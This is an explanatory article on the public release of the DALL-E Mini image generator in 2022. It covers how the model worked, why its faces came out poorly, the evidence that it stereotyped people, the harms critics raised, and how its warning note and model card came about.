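# The debate over releasing DALL-E Mini to the public with little safety warning

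## What DALL-E Mini was and how it reached the public

DALL-E Mini was a free program that generated pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. The machine learning engineer Boris Dayma and a small group of volunteers built it to imitate DALL-E, a model that the AI company OpenAI had announced in January 2021 but had not released. For most of a year, hardly anyone outside the AI community used DALL-E Mini. It went viral in June 2022, and social media filled with grids of small, blurry pictures of scenes such as Yoda robbing a liquor store or Snoopy taking Snoop Dogg to court.

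Dayma's web page carried only a short note about bias. By then, OpenAI and Google had much stronger generators, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, but kept them from the general public on safety grounds. TIME's *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now* reported that month that OpenAI's stated worry was "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". The dispute is over whether Dayma was careless to release the weaker tool to everyone with so little warning, or whether the labs' caution achieved less than they thought.

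### From an announcement to a competition entry

OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (5 January 2021), described the original model as a version of GPT-3, the company's language model, with 12 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns during training. The page showed many sample images, and OpenAI promised to study the model's effects on society later, including bias and lost work. In February, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) explained the method in some detail in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, including the techniques that kept training from failing. A footnote linked to code for the component that compresses images, but OpenAI kept the main model in-house.

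That bothered Dayma, who lives in Houston. "Nobody could play with it," he told Rao in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*. He tweeted that he was going to build one himself but, by his own account, did nothing about it for six months. An event in July 2021, half course and half competition, got him started. Google ran it with Hugging Face, a company whose website stores and runs models made by others. Participants picked a project and got time on Google's computers and help from both companies' engineers.

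Dayma told TIME that he could not have developed his program without OpenAI's paper. He also told Science Focus, in *Dall-E mini*, that he had read the paper and found it so complicated that he would never understand it. Both statements can be true because the team took the paper's overall plan, which was to turn pictures into sequences and then predict the sequences from text, and carried it out with parts that other researchers had already published. Their planning notes on the Hugging Face forum, *DALL-E - mini version*, are mostly about which existing script to adapt and which existing model to retrain. One of the published parts, a model called CLIP, came from OpenAI itself.

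After a day or two of training, the model generated something dark when prompted for a beach at night and something light for a beach by day, but no recognisable beach. By the end of the month, it could generate landscapes. The team won first place, and Dayma told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that the first public version came out at the end of July.

### How a prompt became a picture

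One of Dayma's own test prompts was "the Eiffel Tower on the moon". The following account comes from *DALL-E Mini Explained*, hosted by the software company Weights & Biases. The team wrote it during the event.

The prompt goes first to the encoder of BART, an existing language model. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers depend on all the other tokens in the prompt, so the word "moon" gets different numbers in different prompts.

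The model also handles pictures as sequences of tokens. A second network, a VQGAN, translates between pictures and tokens. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) designed it in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* because a picture written out pixel by pixel is far too long a sequence for this kind of model. A VQGAN learns a codebook, a fixed stock of numbered visual building blocks, and represents any picture as a grid of codebook numbers. DALL-E Mini's codebook had 16,384 entries. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels became a 16 by 16 grid of 256 numbers, each standing for a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. The process is like making a mosaic from a catalogue of numbered tiles, except that the VQGAN blends neighbouring tiles into each other when it draws them.

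So the job of the main network, the BART decoder, is to write a list of 256 tile numbers that suits the prompt. It starts from a marker that means "beginning of sequence" and computes a probability for every one of the 16,384 entries. The program draws one entry at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the list, and runs the decoder again for the next position, now taking the first tile into account. It does this 256 times. If *y* is the prompt and *z*₁ to *z*₂₅₆ are the tiles, the probability of a whole picture is the product of the single steps:

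p(*z*₁, …, *z*₂₅₆ | *y*) = p(*z*₁ | *y*) × p(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *y*) × … × p(*z*₂₅₆ | *z*₁, …, *z*₂₅₅, *y*)

To train the model, the team took a picture with a known caption, used the VQGAN to turn it into 256 tiles, and adjusted the weights so that the decoder gave those tiles a higher probability. Over millions of captioned pictures, the decoder learned which tiles tend to go with which words.

Finally, the VQGAN's decoder turns the finished list into pixels. Because each tile is sampled at random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and many are poor. The program therefore makes a batch, and CLIP scores how well each picture matches the prompt. In the July 2021 tests, the team generated 128 pictures per prompt and kept the best 8.

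OpenAI's DALL-E also predicted image tokens one after another, but it used a single network that processed the caption and picture as one sequence, and OpenAI trained its parts from scratch. The difference users could see came from the number of image tokens per picture, which was 1,024 in DALL-E and 256 in DALL-E Mini.

### Why the faces came out wrong

DALL-E Mini compressed pictures severely. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up 196,608 bytes. DALL-E Mini represents it with 256 tiles, each chosen from 16,384 codebook entries. Each choice takes 14 bits, so the whole picture takes 3,584 bits, or 448 bytes. DALL-E uses 1,024 tiles from a codebook of 8,192, which come to 1,664 bytes, nearly four times as much. A face 64 pixels across gets about 64 tiles in DALL-E but only 16 in DALL-E Mini, which must use them to put two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places.

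Even the longer code loses detail. Ramesh and colleagues compressed and restored photographs without using any text, and found that cat fur, shop lettering and thin lines came back blurred or distorted. Later steps can't repair this, because even the best possible list of tiles looks only as good as the VQGAN can draw it. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) compared compressors on general photographs and on faces, and found that restoration improved both with more tiles per picture and with a larger codebook. Dayma's team chose the short list for speed. In an ordinary network of this type, every token is compared with every other, so four times the tokens means sixteen times the comparisons.

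DALL-E Mini had a second problem with faces. The team started from a VQGAN that others had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, few of which show people, and it drew people badly from the outset. The team trained it for about 20 more hours on more suitable pictures, but faces hardly improved. They suspected that the network had collapsed to using too few of its possible outputs.

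Dayma attributes the model's trouble with faces partly to the viewer. He told Science Focus that it makes as many mistakes on a tree or the Moon, but people don't notice those, while a misplaced eye looks wrong at once. "Really, the model is equally good or bad at everything," he said. That can't be the whole explanation, given what his own team found about ImageNet, but it does explain why a landscape could look acceptable when a portrait didn't.

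Dayma later relied on the model's badly drawn faces to defend it, telling TIME that the dangers were negligible because the pictures were nowhere near photorealistic. But the team had also written in *DALL-E Mini Explained* that the poor quality of people and faces made the model's biases hard to investigate.

### From three days of training to DALL-E Mega

The first version of DALL-E Mini cost little to train. The team used about 15 million captioned pictures, compared with OpenAI's 250 million for DALL-E, and the model had about 0.4 billion parameters, 27 times fewer than DALL-E. Training took three days on a single TPU v3-8, a Google machine with eight processors built for neural networks. At the rental price of the time, $2.40 an hour, the final run would have cost under $200, and the team estimated that trial runs would have added about $1,000. Google lent the machines, so the team paid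 neither amount. These figures exclude what others had spent training BART, CLIP and the VQGAN.

After the competition, Dayma trained a larger version, DALL-E Mega. Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, his training journal from April to June 2022, lists 256 TPU chips in 32 machines, where the first version had used one machine. The network had 24 layers each in its encoder and decoder. The 2021 weights on Hugging Face's *dalle-mini* page take up 1.76 gigabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is 0.44 billion parameters, which matches the team's own figure. The file on Hugging Face's *dalle-mega* page is 10.4 gigabytes, or about 2.6 billion parameters by the same calculation, still little more than a fifth of DALL-E's total.

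The training data must have grown as well, though it is less certain by how much. Dayma told The New Daily (2022) that it was between 400 and 500 million items from the internet. That can't refer to the July 2021 model and presumably describes its successor.

Mega still drew every picture from a list of 256 tiles. Its bigger network chose the tiles better, so it could handle stranger combinations of things and more famous people, but the pictures stayed as coarse as before. This probably explains why people remember that summer's pictures for faces that were smeared but recognizable at a glance.

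### The viral weeks

Most of the public encountered DALL·E Mega under the name DALL·E Mini. At some point before June 2022, the developers added the larger Mega model to the DALL·E Mini page while it was still training, so that visitors would always get the best pictures available, but they kept the page's old title. Hugging Face's official *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, a standard document on the model's makers, uses and limits, confirms that the app combined the two models.

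Dayma thinks the model became popular because it had improved. He told Rao that it could suddenly handle more complex prompts and produce more recognisable people, and that users found they could put celebrities in silly situations. He had not foreseen this, as his own prompts had been things like the Eiffel Tower on the moon. Weird Dall-E Generations, a Twitter account that collected the funniest results, started in February and had more than 890,000 followers by the time TIME wrote about it in June.

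Dayma told TIME that more than 200,000 people a day used the tool. The developers also published a traffic log from early June 2022 in Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini*. It shows requests levelling off at about 1,200 a minute, which made the developers suspicious. They found that a default server setting was rejecting the rest, raised the limit, and saw traffic settle at around 2,000 a minute. That rate comes from a busy period and includes failed requests, so it is a poor basis for estimating a daily total. Press counts of pictures per day are harder to trust. The Decoder's *DALL-E Mini becomes Craiyon* repeated a daily figure from Hugging Face, but at nine pictures a request, the servers in the log would have exceeded it within minutes.

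Heavy traffic also affected image quality. When the servers were quiet, DALL-E Mini generated 64 images for each prompt, and CLIP picked the best nine. In at least one version of the set-up, four people shared the machine when it was busy, and each prompt got 16 images. Once the queue reached 100, the servers refused new requests.

The developers also noticed earlier surges when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and when Google presented Imagen. People who read about these generators could not use them, so they looked for one that was available.

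In June 2022 OpenAI asked for a name change "to avoid confusion", and DALL-E Mini became Craiyon. Dayma told Al-Sibai that he had meant the original name as a kind of homage, like the names ALBERT and CamemBERT for models built on BERT, and that some 300 other projects used the DALL-E name. None of those projects had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, as DALL-E Mini did. Dayma denied that OpenAI was angry, but he doubted that asking for the change was the best approach.

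### Paper, code, weights and demo

"Releasing" a model can mean several things, and confusing them muddles the argument about DALL-E Mini.

A paper describes how a model works, and a reader with enough skill, data and computing power can try to build something similar, as Dayma's team did. Code is the set of instructions for training or running the model. The weights store what the model has learned, and without them an image generator's code produces only noise. Anyone with both the code and the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it or train it further. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is called an open-weight release. In a hosted demo, visitors type a prompt into a web page and get pictures back from a model running on the operator's computers, without receiving a copy of the model.

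OpenAI published a paper on DALL-E and the code for its image compressor, while Dayma's team published nearly everything. The team wrote long public reports, including Dayma's running journal, instead of a formal paper. Its code was on the software-sharing site GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Ecosyste.ms' *DALL·E Mini* entry records more than 1,200 copies made by other GitHub users. The first weights were on Hugging Face from 2021. Newer ones were available through Weights & Biases in early June 2022, and Dayma also put both models on Hugging Face on 28 June, according to the upload histories of Hugging Face's *dalle-mini* (2022) and Hugging Face's *dalle-mega* (2022).

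The 200,000 people a day were using the demo, a page on Hugging Face that passed each prompt to the borrowed Google machines. Dayma controlled the page completely. He could have lengthened its warning, added a filter to refuse certain prompts (Science Focus reported that the demo accepted any prompt), or switched it off overnight.

Dayma had no such control over the weights. By 1 July 2022 another programmer had released *min(DALL·E)* (2022), a stripped-down version that downloaded Dayma's weights and converted them to run in PyTorch, a more widely used software framework. It linked to two other services where people could run it, and it didn't depend on Dayma's page or servers. Even if Hugging Face had deleted the files, copies people had already downloaded would have kept working. A better warning on the demo page would have reached nearly everyone who made a meme that June, but people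 who ran the weights themselves might never have seen it.

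## The harms critics pointed to

TIME reported that Google and OpenAI had much the same fears about image generators in general: harassment and bullying, racist and sexist stereotypes, misinformation, and a loss of trust in genuine photographs. Critics of DALL-E Mini raised most of these worries too, often several in one article.

The harms critics pointed to come about in different ways. A false picture does harm only if it fools someone, while a stereotyped picture has the most effect on people who notice nothing odd about it. A degrading picture is made only if a user asks for it, and a picture of a real person does harm only if viewers can recognise the person. Dayma argued that his pictures were too crude to be dangerous, but the strength of that defence depends on which harm is being considered.

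### Pictures taken for real

A generated picture deceives people only if someone posts it without saying where it came from, and viewers take it for a photograph and believe what it shows. DALL-E Mini's pictures were unlikely to fool viewers, which Dayma saw as a merit. "I can let people discover that technology while still not posing a risk," he told TIME.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who was otherwise scathing about the AI companies' publicity, agreed with him on this point. She doubted that anyone playing with DALL-E Mini believed its pictures showed things that really existed. She argued that chatbots can easily take people in because people look for meaning in language wherever it comes from, but that eyes are harder to trick. Pradeep (2022) conceded the point even in a hostile article for the online magazine Screenshot, *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing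 awfully racist images*. The article repeated a warning from Vox that people could use this kind of AI for fake nudes and political deepfakes, then added that "the results would be horrific, to say the least".

Bender was talking about people who were playing with the tool and knew where the pictures came from. The person at risk is a stranger who later comes across an unlabelled one. Users also liked to ask for formats in which people expect poor quality. One of the most popular posts on Weird Dall-E Generations was "CCTV footage" of Jesus stealing a bike, and a smeared face is less suspicious in security footage than in a portrait. A more serious weakness in the defence is that it could last only as long as the pictures stayed bad, and Dayma was already working to improve them.

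### Stereotypes nobody asked for

If most training pictures with "CEO" in the caption show white men in suits, the model assigns high probabilities to the tiles that depict a white man in a suit when a prompt contains that word. A user who types only "CEO" will then probably get a picture of a white man, despite not specifying race or sex.

In principle, random sampling should at least preserve the proportions in the training data, but newer image generators often fail to do even that. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites a case in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data but only about 10% of those in the output. The survey attributes this to training, which it says pushes a network towards the most probable appearance and so exaggerates any existing skew.

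Bias could also enter when CLIP picked the nine pictures that DALL-E Mini showed, because CLIP is itself biased. Wolfe and Caliskan found that it applies the label "person" most readily to white and male faces, according to Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). If something similar holds for "CEO", the nine pictures shown for that prompt were whiter and more male than the full set the model generated.

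In June 2022 several people published results from trying the tool. TIME typed "CEO" and received nine pictures of a white man in a suit. Every picture for "woman" showed a white woman. Dand (2022), in *LinkedIn Post*, spent a weekend with the demo and reported that every picture for "expert", "data scientist" and "computer scientist" showed "some distorted version of a white male". Pradeep got mostly white men for "CEO" and "lawyers", mostly white women for "nurse", and grids full of white people for "smart girl", "kind boy" and "good person".

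Tyler Berzin, a doctor at Harvard Medical School, typed "a gastroenterologist" into DALL-E Mini and apparently saw only white men. Christian repeated the test for the technology site Futurism, in *That AI Image Generator Is Spitting Out Some Awfully Racist Stuff*, and got nearly identical results. "Nurse" produced only women, and "smart girl" and "good person" produced only light-skinned faces.

The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, recorded these tests as *Incident 262*, dated 11 June 2022. The entry lists Dayma and seven other developers, and gives "Minority Groups and underrepresented groups" as the people they allegedly harmed, but it identifies no particular person who was harmed. An automatic classifier filed the case under unfair discrimination and marked it as unintentional. The entry adds little evidence of its own, since three of its four reports are Christian's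 article, Pradeep's article and Dand's post. The fourth is a Gizmodo piece about the women in saris who kept appearing in the pictures.

### What nine pictures can prove

TIME's grid of nine male CEOs is a very small sample. If a share *p* of the pictures a model draws for a prompt show women, the chance that a grid of nine shows none is (1 − *p*)⁹. With *p* at 28%, that chance is still about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, then, TIME's grid doesn't rule out a model that draws a woman more than a quarter of the time.

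The result for "nurse" is even weaker evidence. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) cites labour statistics showing that 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States are women. A generator that matched that share exactly would produce an all-female grid of nine images 29% of the time. Dand's result for "expert" is stronger evidence. The word refers to no particular occupation, so one might expect about as many women as men. If so, only one grid in 512 would show nine men by chance.

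The testers also chose their prompts because they suspected a stereotype, and readers can't know how many dull results they left out. They judged race and sex by eye, from smeared faces. But different people separately typed "CEO", "nurse" and "good person" and got similar results, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck. The tests are therefore good evidence that the model stereotyped people, though they don't reliably show how much.

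Measuring the degree of bias also requires deciding what an unbiased result would look like. Smith and colleagues explain that some audits use equal shares as the target and others use the makeup of the real workforce. An all-female grid of nurses misses the first target by 50 percentage points and the second by about 13. Neither target is obviously right. Matching the workforce reproduces any discrimination that shaped it, while equal shares would show far more male nurses than actually work on wards.

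In *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images*, Cheong, Abedin and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed occupations instead of relying on a few telling prompts. They found that the model tended to depict dozens of occupations as staffed by only one sex. Pilots, builders and plumbers, for example, were all shown as men. This agreed with what the developers had admitted in the model card. The survey by Smith and colleagues lists the study among those that use occupational statistics as a benchmark.

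The pattern across dozens of occupations matters more than any single example. Most plumbers are men, so a model that draws only male plumbers exaggerates slightly. When the same thing happens in one occupation after another, the model is showing the majority as if it were everyone, much as the survey's account of training would predict.

### Bias in newer generators

The far stronger DALL-E 2 had the same fault. Pradeep quotes WIRED's report on the outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to look for problems. One expert made eight attempts with phrases such as "a man sitting in a prison cell", and all eight returned men of colour. Some experts advised OpenAI to release the model without the ability to draw faces.

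A study four years later still found gender bias in image generators. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose weights anyone can download, and used software to classify the gender of each face. Compared with the American workforce, the versions under-represented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of scientists, but 82% to 99% of the pictured scientists were men. The bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly receded in version 3. A rough comparison on five occupations suggested that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 did a little better.

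*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found that the share of men in the models' pictures closely followed labour statistics, with a correlation of 0.87. The models exaggerated the male majority in typically male jobs but roughly matched the real figures in typically female ones. For GPT Image 1, men averaged 96% across 25 typically male professions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is possible only if the pictures showed all men in 24 professions and no men in the other.

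The gender balance of generated images changes a lot with the wording of the prompt. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney and SDXL for portraits of "a person" and got women in 141 of 192 pictures, the opposite of what they had predicted. When they asked for "a competent person", they got women in 45 of 192. SDXL produced 56 women in 64 pictures for the first prompt and none for the second. The surplus of women for "a person" may be a side effect of developers' attempts to correct bias, such as OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL-E 2.

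Balestri tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four neutral phrases, such as "someone, photorealistic", running each phrase 400 times per model. Google's model produced more women than men and OpenAI's produced more men than women, but more than 96% of the people in each model's pictures were white. TIME's complaint about "woman" would apply to both models.

The skew isn't inevitable, however. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) compared pictures from March and April 2024 by DALL-E 3 and a rival, Ideogram. They sorted occupations by the share of workers in Finland who are women, then counted the women in the pictures.

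| Women in the real workforce | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0% |
| under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's results fell within the real range in every group. There were only four pictures per occupation, so the figures for single jobs mean little, but the totals are hard to attribute to chance. Ideogram's pictures also showed stereotypes. About three quarters of the women were smiling, compared with a third of the men.

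Some biases remain even when the user specifies who should be in the picture. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators, from 2022 models to GPT Image 2 and Midjourney's version 8, with prompts that named a race or nationality. They scored the faces with software that predicts how attractive people would find them. White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in every generator on both main measures.

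The software itself is slightly biased toward white faces. In photographs of real people, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black faces on one measure. The gap was 0.61 for generated faces, so the generators must have widened it.

### From a skewed picture to a skewed judgement

The critics of 2022 were right about what these models produce, but that doesn't settle whether the pictures hurt anyone. Weinmann and colleagues describe the harm as a cycle in which models learn from stereotyped pictures and produce more of them, people who see the results become more attached to the stereotype, and the pictures those people make and share end up in the training data of later models.

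There is some evidence that skewed pictures change what people think. Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which such pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. Messingschlager and Appel (2026) note in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* that people tend to see AI as quite objective, so they may also be less on their guard with a machine.

Alvero and colleagues tested whether generated faces affect hiring decisions. They had 570 American adults rate applicants for a customer service job, some shown with photographs and others with generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Participants who had seen the generated faces then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and chose fewer of them for interviews. The generated faces are the likely cause, because all participants saw the same real candidates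 and retouched photographs had no such effect. But the experiment tested the effect of attractiveness, so it doesn't show that seeing a series of images of white male CEOs makes anyone less willing to appoint a black woman.

The poor quality of DALL-E Mini's images may have reduced this harm, but Dayma had no grounds for saying that it removed it. Dand called the white men in the pictures "distorted" but could still see that they were white men, so the stereotype remained visible. Viewers may also have been less influenced by the images, because someone laughing at a distorted face is perhaps not forming a view of who runs companies. The hiring experiment used lifelike faces, so its results may not apply to DALL-E Mini's crude ones.

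### Ugly pictures on request

Futurism also tried slurs and white supremacist terms as prompts, and Christian reports "alarming results". The model drew burning crosses and Ku Klux Klan rallies when asked, and "Racist caricature of ___" reliably produced a racist caricature. These results have a different cause from the all-female nurses, though Christian treats them as parts of the same problem. A user who types "nurse" may not want the stereotype, which comes from the training data, while a user who types "racist caricature" is asking for one.

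A filter that blocked certain prompts could have stopped many of the caricatures, and Christian suggested that Dayma might block "obviously hurtful prompts". But it would not have helped with "CEO", because the prompt itself is inoffensive.

Developers can also remove hateful pictures from the training data, but it is unclear how thoroughly the team had done this. TIME wrote that Dayma said he had filtered out the worst content, but according to the note on his own page, the model had learned from "unfiltered data from the Internet". Enough hateful content remained in the data for the model to draw a burning cross.

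Futurism's one-word prompt "racism" fits neither pattern. It produced painting-like pictures of what seemed to be Black faces, though the user hadn't asked for a face. It wouldn't make sense to put "racism" on a list of forbidden words, since a teacher might type it as readily as a bigot.

The crudeness of these pictures is hardly a defence. A caricature can insult people who know it isn't a photograph, and a burning cross sent as a threat carries the same message when it is blurry. A better argument in Dayma's favour is that racist drawings and photographs of Klan rallies were easy to find long before June 2022, though DALL-E Mini made it quicker to get one made to order. Christian and Pradeep were both reporting on what the tool would do if someone tried, and neither describes anyone using it to torment a real person.

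### Real people and the "reckoning"

People who weren't famous had some protection against ridicule through DALL-E Mini's pictures, but not against stereotyping. A model can draw a particular person only if it was trained on enough pictures with that person's name in the caption. DALL-E Mini's training data included plenty of pictures of Snoop Dogg but probably few or none of any given schoolteacher. When Futurism typed in the Muslim name of one of its own reporters, though, the pictures reflected assumptions about what someone with such a name would be like.

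A picture could harm a celebrity without looking real, as long as people could recognise the person in it. Newspaper cartoonists have long humiliated politicians with drawings that no reader took for photographs, and a sexual picture of a real woman can degrade her even if everyone knows it is fake. Poor image quality protected people only when it smeared their faces beyond recognition, and many of the celebrities in the June 2022 pictures were still recognisable.

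Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team who by then worked at Hugging Face, spoke to TIME as an independent researcher about the longer-term effects. Mitchell expected accessible text and image generators to bring creative opportunities, but also awful uses such as showing people in compromising situations. "There's going to be a reckoning," Mitchell said. "It's foreseeable."

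In the worst case Mitchell imagined, schoolchildren train a language model to bully a classmate through texts, direct messages and social media until the victim commits suicide. Mitchell had in mind a model like GPT-4chan, which an independent programmer had trained on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racism and misogyny. Hugging Face took GPT-4chan down that June after an outcry.

The bullying example is a weak criticism of DALL-E Mini. The demo took only text, so a bully couldn't upload a photograph of the victim, and the model had no information about the victim's appearance. Anyone who downloaded the weights could in theory have trained the model further on such photographs, but that took skill, and the faces would still have come out smeared. Later generators were realistic and much easier to adapt.

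Mitchell's warning applies better to how such tools were reaching the public. Anyone could put a model on Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told TIME that the company's policy was to politely ask creators to fix harmful models and to remove them only as an "extreme" last resort. Under that policy, much depended on whether a model's creator saw the danger, and Dayma had not foreseen even the celebrity jokes.

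## What the warning said and whether warnings change what users do

Bias was the only danger Dayma's team foresaw, and they put a note about it on the demo page, "right under" the generator, as Christian put it. In a surviving copy of the page, the heading "Bias and Limitations" is followed by three sentences totaling 85 words, and then only credits and links.

The developers wrote that image generators, though impressive, "may also reinforce or exacerbate societal biases". They said DALL-E Mini might produce stereotypes of minority groups because it was trained on unfiltered internet data. They added that nobody had yet fully documented these biases and that details would follow in a model card.

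The note was accurate about stereotypes, as the journalists' tests soon showed, but it left out nearly every other harm that critics raised. It didn't mention violent or sexual pictures, ridicule of real people, or pictures passed off as photographs. Despite its heading, it didn't mention limitations either, such as the distorted faces. It also contained no instructions for visitors, so someone could read and believe all 85 words and still type the same prompt.

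One advantage of a short note is that people might read it. The developers meant to put the rest in the model card, but the model didn't have a proper one when large numbers of users arrived.

### Writing a model card in the middle of a craze

Hugging Face keeps each model's card in a file called README.md, which appears on the model's front page. Anyone with an account can propose a change to the file, and the model's owner decides whether to accept it. The proposals stay public, so readers can piece together how the card came about.

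In June 2022, the model's discussion list on Hugging Face was chaotic. Of the first 25 entries, 17 were proposals to "create" a README, nearly all from casual visitors. Some seem to have mistaken the proposal form for the image generator. One entry is titled "Mickey mouse kicks a baby", and a later one "golden retriever in a suit".

At that point, the text of the card on the model's page came from OpenAI's card for DALL-E's image compressor, so it described the compressor rather than DALL-E Mini. The card was probably a stopgap. When a Hugging Face employee proposed a similar card for the demo page, Marissa explained in *Adding a model card* that this card "just gets in place the basics from the original" and still needed the specifics of DALL-E Mini.

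A volunteer, puffy310, then offered a replacement in *Update README.md*, which condensed the team's technical reports and added some advice. Users were advised to avoid vague prompts, especially about people, and not to make harmful prompts on purpose except for research. A footnote called this common sense "even without enforced restrictions".

The advice about vague prompts was better than anything in the official note, because a user who specifies the person's sex and race is less likely to get a stereotype. But in the Hugging Face discussion, someone from the project asked to reuse the app's text "for now". Hugging Face's staff then said they were writing a more detailed card and asked to incorporate the volunteer's draft. The volunteer agreed, but the final version didn't include the advice about vague prompts.

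Marissa submitted the new card in *Update Model Card*, remarking that it would probably change further, and Dayma accepted it. The entry is undated, but the one just before it, *Update README.md* (doryishunky, 2022), is from 10 June, so the card went up no earlier than that, when the tool was already viral.

The finished model card, which gave the fullest warning about DALL-E Mini, credits ten writers. Dayma is the only one it also lists as a developer. Another of the ten was Margaret Mitchell, who had helped invent the model card format a few years earlier and who warned TIME of a "reckoning".

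Hugging Face's staff also tried to turn off one way of using the model, the test widget that can appear on a model's page and lets visitors try the model without going to a separate demo. A reply on Hugging Face's forum explains that a line at the top of the README turns the widget off. Ezi's *model card updates and hopefully it also deactivates the inference widget* proposed adding that line for DALL-E Mini, and the next proposal in the queue also had "hopefully" in its title. Ezi's (2022) *Model Card & Inference deactivation*, which made the same change for the larger model, went through on 1 July.

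Ezi gave no reason for the larger model's change. It may have been a safety measure, since the widget let people skip the demo page and its note. The widget also may not have worked with such an unusual model. The demo stayed up, and people could still download the weights.

### What the card allowed and forbade

Hugging Face's card was much longer and blunter than the note. It permitted research and personal use, including "creating humorous content", and listed poetry illustrations, fan art and visual puns among the uses people had already found. Its section on bias opened with a content warning. According to the card, the model tended to draw people who looked white, and some pictures put white people in positions of privilege over people of colour.

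The forbidden uses covered most of what the critics feared:

- demeaning or dehumanising pictures of people, cultures or religions
- deliberate promotion of harmful stereotypes
- impersonation without consent
- misinformation
- extreme violence and gore
- sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it"
- sharing copyrighted material in breach of its terms

Some of these rules seem odd given how people used the tool. The rule on sexual content protects people who might see the picture, so a woman shown in one without her consent would have to rely on the rules about impersonation and cruelty. The card also ruled out pictures that people would "foreseeably find disturbing, distressing, or offensive", which is hard to reconcile with the humour that made the tool famous. In an interview with Dayma, Al-Sibai praised a picture of Richard Nixon snorting cocaine in the Oval Office.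 It was both humorous content and a demeaning picture of a real person, though Nixon was already dead.

The list in the misuse section was not binding, because the model's Apache 2.0 licence placed no conditions on the kind of pictures people made.

The card ended its discussion of bias with three recommendations: users should learn about the model's biases; someone should filter out problematic content, for instance with software that detects violence or pornography; and future work should use more diverse training data. The note on the demo page partly met the first. The second was up to Dayma, who ran the demo, which raises the question of what he had already filtered.

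### Which filters existed

Dayma's claim to have filtered out the worst content is hard to reconcile with the words "unfiltered data" in his note, which the card repeated. Science Focus reported that the tool was "not filtered at all".

Part of the confusion comes from the word "filter". It can mean a data filter that cleans the training pictures, a prompt filter that blocks requests, or an output filter that checks the finished picture and holds it back if, for example, it looks pornographic.

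Science Focus contrasted DALL-E Mini with the generators from Google and OpenAI, explaining that people could prompt it for anything from celebrities playing Quidditch to racism and extreme violence. Futurism's tests with slurs and the volunteer's phrase about "enforced restrictions" support this. There was probably no output filter either, since the card recommended adding one.

Dayma seems to have been talking about the data. He told Al-Sibai that some early models, made by other people, produced sexual pictures in response to "something very innocent", and that he had tried to prevent this. He didn't explain how, but the obvious way is to remove sexual pictures from the training set. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training pictures as coming from public datasets "filtered to remove sexual and violent imagery".

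Dayma's account therefore conflicts with a card he helped write. Most likely, the data had been filtered for nudity and gore but not for stereotypes, which were the subject of the note. The burning crosses fit this explanation, because a filter for nudity and gore would let through a picture of a Klan rally. It is also possible that the note was out of date and the card copied its wording. In either case, the word "unfiltered" was a poor guide for visitors, who could have taken it to mean that nudity might appear.

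Filtering training data can also make bias worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on data without the violent and sexual pictures. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit material when people asked for it, but the filter had also created or amplified biases towards certain groups. This can happen if, for example, a filter for sexual content removes pictures of women more often than pictures of men, because men then make up a larger share of the pictures the model learns from. If Dayma did remove the worst pictures, he may have worsened the bias that his note was about.

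In a statement quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, refused prompts that might break its rules, and used both software and people to monitor use. DALL-E Mini had at most the filtered training data. Pradeep raised the possibility of adding controls or a way to report pictures. In *Boris please read me* on Hugging Face, a user asked for a button to report "sensitive" images. Another replied that refreshing the page was easier and that reports would impose one person's taste on everybody else.

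### What has to happen before a warning works

Putting a filter on the demo would have changed what the tool did for every visitor. A warning leaves the tool as it is and works only through the people who read it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, summarises earlier research on warnings as a sequence: people must notice the warning, understand it, consider it relevant to what they are doing, and then act on it. Losing people at any step loses them for good, so the share who end up behaving differently is a product:

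P(acts) = P(notices) × P(understands, having noticed) × P(finds it relevant, having understood) × P(acts, having found it relevant)

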